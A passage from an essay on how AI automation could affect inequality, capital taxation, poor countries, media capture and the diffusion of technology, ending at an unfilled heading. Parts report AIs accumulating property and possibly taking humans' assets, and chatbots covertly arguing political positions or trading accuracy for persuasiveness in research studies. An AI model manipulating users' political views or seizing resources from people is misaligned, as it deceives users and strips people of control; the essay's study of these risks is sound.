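| AI as a tool | Settles below 100% | Keeps the rest | Rises, then falls to zero | Rises, then falls back towards its earlier level |
| Some essential tasks automated | Settles below 100% | Keeps the rest | Rises, perhaps for longer, then falls to zero | Same pattern, perhaps for longer |
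| All essential tasks automated | Rises towards 100% | Falls towards zero | May soar, then falls to zero | Rises to the level of inequality in capital, perhaps higher for a time |

The software's share falls to zero in every scenario. In the last scenario, this happens because a company can copy its software onto every available chip almost at once. After that, only more chips can increase output. This fits the possibility that profits will move from the AI labs to data centre owners as models become cheap. The labs could still earn an enormous amount in the meantime.

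Growiec and colleagues measure inequality as a variance, weighting the inequality of each input by the square of its share of income. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skill has a variance of 1, capital has a variance of 4, and skilled people don't tend to own more capital. If capital earns 35% of income, total inequality is 0.35² × 4 + 0.65² × 1, or about 0.9. If capital earns all income, total inequality rises to 4, more than four times as high, even though nobody's share of the capital has changed.

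The effect could be worse than this measure shows. The measure uses logarithms, so it can't include households that own no capital, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt.

The framework does not specify saving behaviour or market power, so it gives no dates. In its first two scenarios, inequality eventually falls again, but under the theory that could take ten years or sixty. In the last scenario, inequality falls again only if governments act or ownership changes.

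### Who would receive the income

Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise towards 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100%. But company stock is much more concentrated than wealth as a whole, and poorer households that own anything tend to own part of a house.

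An ordinary house is close to the worst asset to hold in an automated economy. It isn't used to make chips, robots or energy, and the very rich will not compete to buy it. It also comes with little valuable land. The median American house costs about $411,000, which could buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building, which wears out, or from being near other people, which may matter less once nobody commutes to work.

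Allowing for this, Trammell and Patel suggest the income Gini might settle at about 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

One reason to expect the gains to spread more widely is that the developers of earlier technologies usually kept only a small part of the profits. Railways, for example, enriched the people who bought and sold goods more than the engineers or the owners of the lines. If AI follows this pattern, shares in ordinary companies that use it could do well. That would help people with pension savings, but not people who own no shares.

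### Why the gap might keep growing

A wealth Gini of 0.95 would be extreme but stable. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an argument that the distribution of wealth would stay fixed because everyone would have about equally good AI advisers and earn the same return, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Nobody could work their way up any more, but the rich would not pull further ahead.

Trammell and Patel expect the rich to pull ahead, because they tend to save more of their income and can get better returns. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, probably because they could afford better managers and had access to more investments. If two families start with equal fortunes and one grows 10% a year and the other 8%, the first fortune will be 2.5 times as large as the second after 50 years and more than six times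 as large after a century.

In the past, two things held this process back. As capital accumulated, returns fell and wages rose, and great fortunes seldom lasted. Heirs wasted them, foundations gave them away, wars destroyed them, and new entrepreneurs overtook the old rich. With full automation, machines that somebody owned would do the work of entrepreneurs. People might live much longer, and AI could manage a family trust for centuries under the same instructions. A family that spent its fortune could not earn it back. Young people without wages would have nothing to save, so their wealth would depend on what their parents chose to give them.

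The claim about returns is weaker than it was when Trammell and Patel published it. They emphasized that small savers can't invest in private AI companies. By June, Trammell was telling Patel that the leading AI labs would probably go public before long and that investing in the whole market would probably keep getting easier. If Trammell is right, most of any further concentration of wealth would have to come from differences in how much people save.

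Wealth might become concentrated even if only a few owners keep building their fortunes. Imas argued in the interview that tycoons usually want admiration, and that many end up spending their money or building libraries. Patel replied that the exceptions, who never stop accumulating, will eventually own most of the wealth. Mark Zuckerberg pays for martial arts instructors, but most of his fortune stays in Meta shares, which finance more data centres. Trammell agreed that such people already exist, but so far death and careless heirs have broken up most of their fortunes.

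Stratechery questions how much this would matter, asking why people should mind not owning robots if the robots meet all their material needs. Zvi would happily accept freedom from ageing and a thousand times today's wealth, even if other people owned whole galaxies, but he worries that owners could turn their wealth into power.

### Who would pay a tax on capital

If nothing else stops inequality from growing, the obvious remedy is to tax capital. Trammell and Patel call for a tax that is steep, worldwide and progressive. Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying it. If investors refuse to invest for less than 5% a year after tax, and the government takes half of their return, capital has to earn 10% before tax. Investors then stop building anything that would have earned between 5% and 10%. With less equipment, workers produce and earn less, while investors still get 5% after tax.

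The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more such a tax shrinks the capital stock. Albrecht therefore sees a contradiction in the argument, because capital that multiplies rapidly and moves anywhere can also escape taxation. An agreement among all countries would stop capital from moving abroad but could not force anyone to save.

This is a serious problem in the extreme case where savers accept no reduction in their return. Wages would then fall by more than the tax raised, so workers would lose even if they received all the revenue. But the capital stock would take time to shrink, because data centres that are already built would stay in use. Their owners would bear most of a new tax until the equipment wore out. Later, if hardly anyone earned a wage, the tax could do little harm through lower wages. Zvi points out that such an economy would be so rich that a very small tax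 could support everyone. Albrecht's objection is therefore strongest for the decades in between, when the capital stock has had time to shrink but many people still depend on wages.

Trammell and Patel expect a capital tax to slow growth more in an automated economy than it does today, because growth would then come mainly from accumulating capital, but they would still impose one.

### Poor countries and catch-up growth

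For about 75 years the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They have plenty of workers who lack good equipment, so imported machines and methods can raise their output quickly. So the mechanism that raised wages as owners accumulated capital also narrowed the gap between countries.

Full automation would remove this advantage. A robot factory would produce as much in a country with few workers as in one with many, so a large workforce would no longer attract investment. Trammell and Patel conclude, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, that countries' relative incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. A country that started with a tenth as much capital per person as another would continue to have about a tenth as much income per person. Its income could still grow fast, but it would stop catching up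 with richer countries.

Natural resources would help a few countries, such as the Gulf states, where energy is attracting data centres. They would do little for poor countries as a whole, since natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. Foreigners also own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of those in South Africa. Similarly, Growiec and colleagues argue that income from AI leaves a country if foreigners own the machines and the software, and that domestic inequality is the same whether that income goes to foreign shareholders or to an AI acting for itself.

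Imas is less certain that poor countries would fall behind. In the conversation with Patel, he said AI might resemble electricity, which mainly benefits the companies and households that use it, or social media, where the platforms kept most of the profit. Open models that trail the best by only a few months make the first outcome more likely. Countries can also skip stages of development, as Nigeria did with mobile banking, which is much more common there than in Germany. Trammell would prefer poor countries to start buying shares in the global economy now, while their savings can still buy a useful stake. But many of these countries have little to invest, and some of the companies they would most want to own are not yet for sale.

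### Whether people would still own the capital

The argument assumes that today's property rights survive. Zvi accepts that inequality would grow without limit if all the assumptions held, but lists some that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. People would have to remain the main owners of capital, make sensible decisions among minds far more capable than their own, and be able to rely on the law to protect their property, however much they owned. If AIs could own property, the best investors among them would soon own most of it. If they couldn't, it might be hard to run an economy in which they did nearly all the work.

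Beren (2024) had already argued in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that people would probably not keep their capital in a competitive AI economy. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raised this in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. He argued that rapid change creates new kinds of assets and that AIs would know better than people which ones to buy, so the human share could fall to roughly zero without any theft.

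Growiec and colleagues describe a version of this future in which autonomous AIs respect human property but accumulate their own faster than people do. Inequality among people might then decline even as their combined share of the world's income shrank toward zero.

In an interview with Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi suggests that AIs with their own property would leave human owners alone, because they would want property to be secure in general and seizing human assets could disrupt the capital markets they relied on. This would hold even if people did no useful work and lived entirely off their investments. Zvi doubts it, because AIs could agree to respect one another's property and still take everyone else's. Human societies have often done this to groups that were rich but had little power.

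Trammell and Patel assume that property will survive. They say they aim to explore what follows if Piketty's model comes to fit the world, so they do little to defend this assumption. The objection that property might not survive is probably the hardest to settle, because there is no precedent for owners who are so much less capable than the things they own.

Property rights could also weaken in ways that help people without capital. Thompson expects ideas about property to change considerably as abundance spreads. Zvi predicts that a democracy still in control of its capital would respond to extreme inequality with massive redistribution, including confiscation. The wait would then depend mainly on how soon voters noticed what was happening and acted.

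## How control of media and AI assistants could prolong the wait

Voters can act on extreme inequality only if they notice it and believe a remedy would work. Most people learn about taxes and public spending from newspapers, television, social media and, increasingly, AI assistants. A small group that owned both the AI and these sources of information could use its influence over the public to protect its wealth.

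Rich people can buy media companies or pay for publicity, and the coverage can persuade some voters that redistribution would be wasteful or would hurt them. Governments may then redistribute less, which leaves the rich with more money to spend on further influence. Economists call it media capture when owners, governments or paying interests decide what the media report.

The campaign against the American estate tax, a tax on large inheritances, shows how this can start. Only the richest 1% to 2% of Americans paid the tax. *Inequality and Media Capture* (Petrova, 2007) cites an estimate that 18 very rich families had spent $490 million since 1998 to get rid of it, mostly on publicity. The campaign cost them less than 1% of the up to $71.6 billion they stood to save. The controlling owner of The Seattle Times used the newspaper, fairly liberal on most other issues, to campaign for repeal.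 In surveys, half of Americans believed most families had to pay the tax, and a third believed they would have to pay it themselves.

Congress voted in 2001 to repeal the estate tax temporarily, with the support of 40% to 70% of the public, depending on the poll. The surveys don't prove that the publicity caused the misunderstanding. The tax disappeared only in 2010, then came back with a much larger exemption than before the campaign.

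### A model of bought news

Petrova built a model to work out when such a campaign is worth the money. It has a rich minority, a poorer majority and one newspaper. A person with income *W* has this level of well-being:

$$U = W(1-t) + \sqrt{G}, \qquad G = btY$$

Here *t* is the tax rate, *Y* is average income, *G* is the amount of public services and *b* measures how much service each unit of tax buys. Public spending works either well (*b* is high) or badly (*b* is low). The rich know which, but most other people have to rely on the newspaper. Each person's preferred tax rate is

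$$t^* = \frac{bY}{4W^2}$$

People want higher taxes when public spending works well. The majority sets the tax, and the rich always want a lower tax than the majority does. When spending works well, the rich can therefore gain by paying a newspaper to report that it works badly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the richest fifth earn twice the average income and everyone else earns three-quarters of it. Average income is 1, and *b* is 0.9 when spending works well and 0.45 when it works badly. The majority would vote for a 40% tax in the first case and a 20% tax in the second. The rich would prefer a tax below 6% even when spending works well.

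Readers know that someone may have bought the newspaper. If *p* is the chance that a negative report is false, they vote for

$$t = \frac{Y}{4W_L^2}\left[(1-p)\sqrt{b_L} + p\sqrt{b_H}\right]^2$$

where *W_L* is the income of the majority, and *b_L* and *b_H* are the low and high values of *b*. With a one-in-four chance that the report is false, the tax is 24%. The rich will pay up to their total gain from having a 24% tax instead of 40%. The newspaper accepts if the bribe covers its cost of lying, which includes lost readers and varies from one occasion to the next. As lies become more common, readers grow more suspicious and each lie becomes less useful. The model settles where readers' suspicion matches the true frequency of lies.

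Now suppose that the richest fifth earn only 1.5 times the average. They have less to fear from the majority's vote, and if voters are just as suspicious as before, they would pay only about a third as much for the lie. Suppose also that spending is equally likely to work well or badly, and that the cost of lying is equally likely to be anywhere between almost nothing and nearly three times what the rich in the first society would pay. When spending works well, the rich then pay for the lie one time in three in the first society and about one time in ten in the more equal one. So inequality can increase media capture even when voters are fully rational.

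But rational voters also weaken the loop. Readers who distrust the newspaper also discount its honest reports, so in the first society they vote for 24% instead of 20% when spending works badly. Averaged over all occasions, the tax falls only from 30% to 29.6%. When redistribution would work well, which is the case that matters most here, the average tax falls further, from 40% to about 35%. Capture would probably cause a much longer wait only if voters underestimated it, as the estate tax surveys suggest they sometimes do.

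The rich have less reason to bribe news outlets if many voters have another source that nobody can bribe. They also have less reason in an autocracy, where they don't need the majority's consent. Russia abolished its inheritance tax in 2005 after President Putin proposed the change, and Petrova found only three articles in more than 100 Russian newspapers that discussed its possible benefits and drawbacks.

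Petrova also compared up to 102 countries between 1994 and 2003. More unequal countries had less press freedom, and the link was stronger in democracies. It remained after allowing for fixed differences between countries. But half the countries had at most two usable measurements of inequality, and the press freedom scores also reflect pressure from the state, so this is fairly weak support for the model.

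### The cost of silencing many outlets

With one newspaper, the rich have only one bribe to pay. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, worked out what happens with many. In their model a government wants to hide evidence of its own failings. An outlet that is alone in reporting the story wins the whole audience, so each outlet demands the full value of that audience in exchange for silence. The government can capture the media only if

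$$n \le \frac{r}{\tau a}$$

where *n* is the number of outlets, *r* is the value of staying in power, *a* is the value of the whole audience and *τ* is what it costs the government to deliver one dollar of benefit to an outlet. If staying in power is worth $100 million, the audience is worth $10 million and each dollar of benefit costs $2 to deliver, the government can silence five outlets but not six.

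Governments sometimes pay large sums to control the media. The head of Peru's intelligence service under President Fujimori kept records of the bribes he paid, and the media received about a hundred times as much as judges and politicians did.

Governments can more easily do favours for a media owner that has other businesses. Until 2003 the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's three largest national newspapers, and governments could reward it with limits on car imports or subsidies for new cars. A government could similarly reward a company that owns both a news channel and data centres, since the company needs electricity, building permits and often public contracts.

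Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Where the five largest newspapers had more than three-quarters of the market, national leaders had been in office for an average of 10.8 years, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere. Long-serving leaders may have caused the concentration, so the difference only roughly indicates how much longer capture could keep a government in power.

In the model, the protection from having many outlets depends on every voter learning the news as soon as one outlet reports it. That may not hold on the internet, where thousands of websites can publish a story but a few feeds, search engines and assistants largely determine how many people see it. An owner who controls these may have little need to silence the websites.

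### Votes and budgets after a change of channel

Silvio Berlusconi's television network in Italy provides the best evidence on how long an owner's influence can last. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) compared towns that could receive the network before 1985 with similar towns that got it a few years later. Early access was partly a matter of chance, because hills and mountains blocked the signal in some places.

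Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994. His party's vote share was about one percentage point higher in the towns that had early access to his television channels, and the gap lasted for five elections, until 2008, almost 25 years after the difference in access ended. The effect was close to ten points among people who had first received the channels before the age of ten or after 55, the groups that watched the most television.

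Politics was probably not the original aim of Berlusconi's television channels, which carried almost nothing but entertainment and films until 1991. Durante and colleagues found that people who grew up with the channels did worse on reading and arithmetic tests as adults and were less interested in politics, and that Berlusconi's party was especially popular with such voters. Older viewers grew attached to the channels and later watched their news, which favoured Berlusconi. By 2013 his party had lost this advantage, and the towns with early access gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party. The channels therefore had a lasting effect on the kind of politics that appealed to viewers, but did not permanently tie them to one owner.

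Berlusconi's dominance of the market lasted about as long. In 1984 judges ordered his transmitters confiscated because private networks were not allowed to broadcast nationally. The government of his political ally Bettino Craxi issued a decree lifting the restriction, and a 1990 law largely confirmed the decree. Viewers got many more channels only after Italy began switching to digital television in 2008.

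Owners can also change the news quickly. In September 2017 the Sinclair Broadcast Group, whose local American stations tend to lean to the right, finished buying 14 more stations. These stations then spent about three percentage points more of their news on national politics than others in the same areas did, an increase of roughly a quarter, mostly at the expense of local politics. The language of their coverage also moved to the right. Ratings did not rise, so viewers probably had not wanted the change. Sinclair may have made it partly to save money, because many stations can share one national report. The data cover only the first four months, too short a time to show any effect on elections.

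Estimates of the effect of the cable channel Fox News are larger. Its channel number varies from place to place and affects how much people watch it, but is unrelated to local characteristics that predict voting. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used this variation to estimate that watching an extra two and a half minutes a week raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among people who watched more because of the channel's position. According to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the paper also estimated that the channel as a whole added nearly four points to George W. Bush's vote in 2004 and more than six to John McCain's in 2008. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that removing the left-leaning channel MSNBC could also flip a close election.

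Some evidence also supports the next step in the loop, from votes to redistribution. *How Cable News Reshaped Local Government* (Ash and Galletta, 2023) used the same differences in channel position and found that more exposure to Fox News lowered local governments' revenue and spending. An earlier draft by Galletta and Ash traced the changes mainly to property taxes and public hospitals, and found that MSNBC had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that media can change how much governments redistribute. The MSNBC result also shows that owners can push in different directions, and the loop works only if most of the influential ones push against redistribution.

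### Persuasion by chatbot

Unlike a television programme, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. In a study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models, which in most cases had been instructed to change the person's mind on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. With the most persuasive combination of model and instructions, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

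A month after people talked to one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect on their opinions remained. If the effect kept fading at that rate, only about 1% would be left after five months. But a company that can always reach its users could repeat the message. If each monthly conversation added nine points and 40% of the accumulated effect survived to the next month, the total would level off at 15 points. That assumes the tenth conversation would sway people as much as the first, which is doubtful.

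The chatbots persuaded mainly by filling their answers with facts, or with statements that looked like facts. Telling a newer version of GPT-4o to focus on information made it more persuasive, but cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Tailoring the argument to the person's characteristics increased persuasion by less than one point. The personal data that large companies hold may therefore give them less of an advantage than many people feared, which is mildly reassuring.

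It is less clear whether the owners of the biggest models would have an advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. They also had a small open model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a second AI to choose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly equal to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Campaigners for redistribution could use the same method. But the largest gain came from changes OpenAI made to GPT-4o during later training, which outsiders can't easily copy.

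In later experiments, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so when the aim is action, AI may be better at mobilising supporters than at converting opponents. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), contests of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most powerful systems rather than human skill.

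All the participants in these experiments had agreed to talk, and the researchers paid them, but someone who asks an assistant for a recipe may not want to discuss taxes.

### Assistants in ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under more normal conditions. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the topic came up naturally. The experiment is especially relevant here because a basic income is one way to share the gains from AI.

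Eight weeks of secret arguments moved participants' opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average view). In a separate group, one open conversation on the subject moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret arguments would have shifted the result by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

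The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to discuss a basic income. It mentioned the idea in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never came across it, even though the researchers had added features to the site to encourage talk about the economy. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it usually wrote only a few sentences about it.

The effect also seems to have faded quickly. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had raised a relevant topic with the chatbot within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had done so within a week. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because people who talk about such topics may differ from others. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over time.

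These users were also more likely than the others to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it, although they had used it just as much. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue openly to change many minds, which would make the company easier to catch and regulate.

This is the strongest evidence against the fear that assistants will quietly keep voters from demanding a share, but the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training, and tested arguments on a single issue. Sinclair's stations mainly changed which subjects they covered, and an assistant could similarly leave things out or rely on certain sources. People may also bring politics to their assistants more often in future. In late September 2026, about 5.75% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude touched on politics, public policy or social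 issues, but only 0.51% were about elections or voting.

Social media feeds show people posts they haven't asked for, and experiments with feeds have had mixed results. Before the 2020 US election, Meta let academics show randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking. Over three months, these users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. However, the experiment tested ordinary ranking, not an owner's attempt to favour one side.

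In 2023, researchers ran a similar experiment on X with nearly 5,000 American users. Within seven weeks, people who switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on several current issues. People who switched the ranking off did not move back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off, so a temporary change in ranking can have lasting effects.

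Owners have already altered assistants. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated topics such as baseball, as Velez and colleagues recount. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In July a user complained that Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk publicly apologised for the answer and promised to fix it, and Grok soon began naming low birth rates instead, a frequent concern of Musk's. People spotted both changes quickly because Grok replies in public on X. A change in private conversations could take longer to notice, unless outsiders regularly ask each assistant the same questions and compare the answers.

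### Owners of both AI and media

Several companies and families combine large AI holdings with large media holdings.

| Owner | AI holdings | Media holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Gemini models, the largest stock of AI compute | Google Search, YouTube |
| Meta | Its own models and data centres | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
| SpaceX, under Elon Musk | Grok and its data centres | X |
| Microsoft | Data centres, part of OpenAI | LinkedIn, Bing |
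| Larry Ellison and family | Large stake in Oracle | Paramount, which owns CBS; part of TikTok's US business through Oracle |
| Jeff Bezos | Large stake in Amazon | The Washington Post |

Most of these combinations are recent. SpaceX acquired xAI, which already owned X, in February 2026. The Ellisons took over Paramount in August 2025, and Oracle bought its 15% stake in TikTok's American business in January 2026. But Bezos has owned The Washington Post since 2013.

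These owners have similar interests in some policies that would spread the gains, such as higher taxes on capital or stricter competition law, even though they compete with one another and don't share a political programme. In the estate tax campaign, one prominent supporter of repeal was a committed Democrat who backed the Republicans only on that issue.

Audiences can punish an owner they distrust by leaving. After Bezos stopped The Washington Post from endorsing a presidential candidate in October 2024, about 250,000 subscribers cancelled within days. Leaving a social network is harder because people would lose their contacts, and so is leaving an assistant that has years of their personal information. Competition between assistants is therefore most useful if people can easily take their data with them.

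An honest assistant could speed up redistribution. Someone who thinks most families pay estate tax can now correct the mistake in a few seconds by asking one. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a large effect for a short conversation. In Petrova's model, such an assistant would be the other source of information, and it would protect voters only as long as the rich can't buy it. It also has to reach people who wouldn't think to ask.

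### Cheap persuasion in the hands of rivals

If persuasion did become cheap, its effect would depend on how many groups could use it. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change public opinion. Because the policy it wants varies with circumstances, a single elite does best to keep the public almost evenly split, so that it can win a majority for either policy by changing a few minds. As persuasion gets cheaper, the elite moves opinion toward that split faster.

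Two opposed elites that take turns in power face a different problem, since an even split is also easy for the rival to exploit. Each may therefore try to build a majority so large that the rival would have to spend at least as much to overturn it as the victory was worth. Suppose winning is worth 1 and moving a share *x* of the public costs *kx²*. The safe majority is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}}$$

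If *k* is 25, a majority of 70% is safe. If persuasion gets cheaper and *k* falls to 10, the elite needs a majority of 82%. If *k* is 4, only a unanimous public is safe, and below 4 no majority is. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, low costs then push opinion back towards an even split.

This suggests that cheap persuasion alone would not let one side lock in public opposition to redistribution if the other side had equally good tools. If only the AI owners had them, they could keep just over half of voters on their side and so block any reform that threatened them. The model doesn't include calendar time, so it can't be used to estimate how many years this would last. It also assumes that the elite can shift opinion as far as it is willing to pay for, which the eight-week experiment gives good reason to doubt.

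### How long earlier controls lasted

Two historical cases give a better idea of the timescale. In the first, Britain used a tax to keep newspapers away from the poor. Parliament introduced a stamp duty on newspapers in 1712 and raised it to fourpence a copy in 1815. A typical newspaper then cost about sevenpence, more than most workers could regularly afford. In the early 1830s radicals such as Henry Hetherington began selling unstamped papers for a penny. The authorities imprisoned hundreds of sellers, but the illegal papers still reached a very large readership.

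In 1836 Parliament cut the duty to a penny and increased the penalties for evading it. Respectable newspapers became cheaper, while most of the unstamped papers disappeared or had to raise their prices. The compulsory stamp ended only in 1855, 143 years after it was introduced and 40 years after the increase to fourpence. Yet mass evasion had brought the duty down sharply in only about five years.

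In the second case, private owners kept competitors from getting news reports. The Associated Press (AP) is a cooperative through which American newspapers share reports. In 1900 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that it had to serve any newspaper willing to pay. The AP closed its Illinois company and started again in New York, where it could still let members block local competitors. The Chicago Tribune used this power against the Chicago Sun, which began publishing in 1941. The federal government sued the following year, and in 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled that the restrictions violated competition law. The AP had kept them for 45 years after the Illinois ruling, but lost them within three years of the federal lawsuit. Excluded newspapers were at a disadvantage, but they could still publish using reports bought from smaller agencies such as United Press.

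Open-weight models are the nearest modern equivalent of the unstamped press, because anyone with enough hardware can run one without a large AI company's permission. They currently trail the best closed models by only a few months, so a lack of independent AI is unlikely to keep voters uninformed for decades. Getting their output to people may be harder. A government could require the owners of feeds and app stores to carry competing assistants on equal terms, much as the courts opened the AP to competing newspapers. The AP's move to New York shows why one state's rules might not be enough.

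In both cases, control lasted for decades and then weakened within a few years of a serious challenge. The challengers in both could organise, publish and go to court, and they eventually won. Control of information could last much longer where owners and governments can prevent such challenges.

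## How long new technologies take to reach users and lower prices

Even if AI owners could hold off higher taxes for decades, other people could still gain from AI in two ways that need no vote. They can use it themselves, and they can pay less for what companies make with it. Most major inventions have eventually brought both gains. The wait has often been long, because rearranging work around a machine takes much longer than buying it, and because many people could not get the machine at all.

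### Arrival and intensity of use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured the spread of 25 technologies across 139 countries. The oldest is a spinning machine from 1779 and the newest is the internet, which they date to 1983. They divide adoption into two parts. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The intensity of use is how widely the country uses it afterwards, allowing for the country's wealth.

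Both measures come from the same kind of graph, such as one that plots a country's telephone lines over time, relative to the size of its economy. The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, with much the same shape in every country. If telephones arrived in one country 20 years later than in another, its curve lies 20 years further to the right. A country that uses telephones less, even in the long run, has a lower curve.

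Records seldom show when the first telephone or tractor arrived in a country, so Comin and Mestieri infer the date from the bend in the adoption curve. A curve that is still bending sharply suggests that the technology arrived recently. The method fails if the data begin after the bend, and only 65% of the estimates were good enough to keep. Some of those still place the telegraph's arrival in a few countries before its invention, so the averages are more reliable than the estimate for any one country.

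The average lag across all technologies and countries was 42 years.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity of use (Western level = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 | 72 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
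| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

The last column is an index of how far weaker use of a technology reduces the average country's productivity relative to 17 "Western" countries, including Japan. It is not a count of machines, so the 83 for spindles means the average country got about a sixth less out of them.

New technologies used to reach Western countries decades before they reached others, but the gap has narrowed. Comin and Mestieri's trend lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 typically took 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach any other. For a technology invented in 1983, the figures are about 11 and 14 years, so the gap shrank from 42 years to roughly three. An earlier version of the study, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*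 (2013), reports that Indonesia was 131 years behind Britain with steam and motor ships, while Vietnam was only 11 years behind the United States with personal computers.

The gap in intensity of use, however, widened. On the trend lines, countries outside the West reached 55% of the Western level of use for a technology from 1820, but only 24% for one from 1983. This finding is less certain because the trend explains only about a tenth of the variation. The gaps for cars and telephones, for example, are wider than those for personal computers and mobile phones, which are much newer. Comin and Mestieri considered whether the gap opened once, around 1860, and then stayed open, but a steady widening fits their data better. The trend is too weak to predict that AI will have the widest gap yet, but there is good evidence that early arrival does not lead to equal use.

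Unequal use of technology has had large effects on income. In 1820 the average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in the spread of technology account for about three-quarters of this increase. Much of the widening in the nineteenth century came from technologies reaching non-Western countries late, and much of it in the twentieth came from those countries using them less. In the 2013 version of their model, income takes about 120 years to get halfway to its new path after a lasting acceleration in invention, such as the Industrial Revolution. In a standard growth model, it takes 14 years.

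### Steam engines and factory motors

Steam was slow to raise productivity, even in Britain. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, about 0.2 points between 1830 and 1850, and about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870. Its contribution therefore peaked roughly a century after Watt's patent.

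Part of the explanation is that if steam doubles output per worker in industries that make up 2% of the economy, the whole economy gains only 2%. Early engines also burned so much coal that many mills did better with water wheels. High-pressure engines, which needed less fuel, became common only after 1850. Kishtainy also points out that steam power meant building factories and moving workers into them.

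The economist Paul David described a similar delay with electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and about 3% of homes had electric light. The motors' share of factory power reached half around 1920. Manufacturing productivity growth sped up sharply in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of motors.

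This took 40 years because factories were built around steam power. A single steam engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shaft to the machines, which had to stand within its reach. The whole system turned even when only one machine was in use, and a fault could stop everyone's work. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel but worked much as before.

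The larger gains came when every machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use light single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Besides the motors, an owner needed a new building, engineers who knew how to design it and managers who knew how to run it. An owner whose old factory still worked had a good reason to wait until it wore out, so electrification went fastest in growing industries that were building new plants anyway.

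### The wiring of American farms

Factory owners could decide when to change, but farmers depended on power companies, which preferred towns because a mile of line served many more customers there. In 1935, more than half a century after Edison's station opened, only about one American farm in ten had electricity, while most city homes did.

In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration, which made low-interest loans for power lines, mostly to cooperatives that farmers set up. Power companies had taken 53 years to connect the first tenth of farms. Most of the rest got electricity in the next 18 years, and by 1953 more than 90% of farms had it. The loans weren't the only reason, since farm incomes also recovered after the Depression. Still, the case suggests that the last people to get a technology may wait for a political decision rather than a lower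 price.

### How far AI has spread

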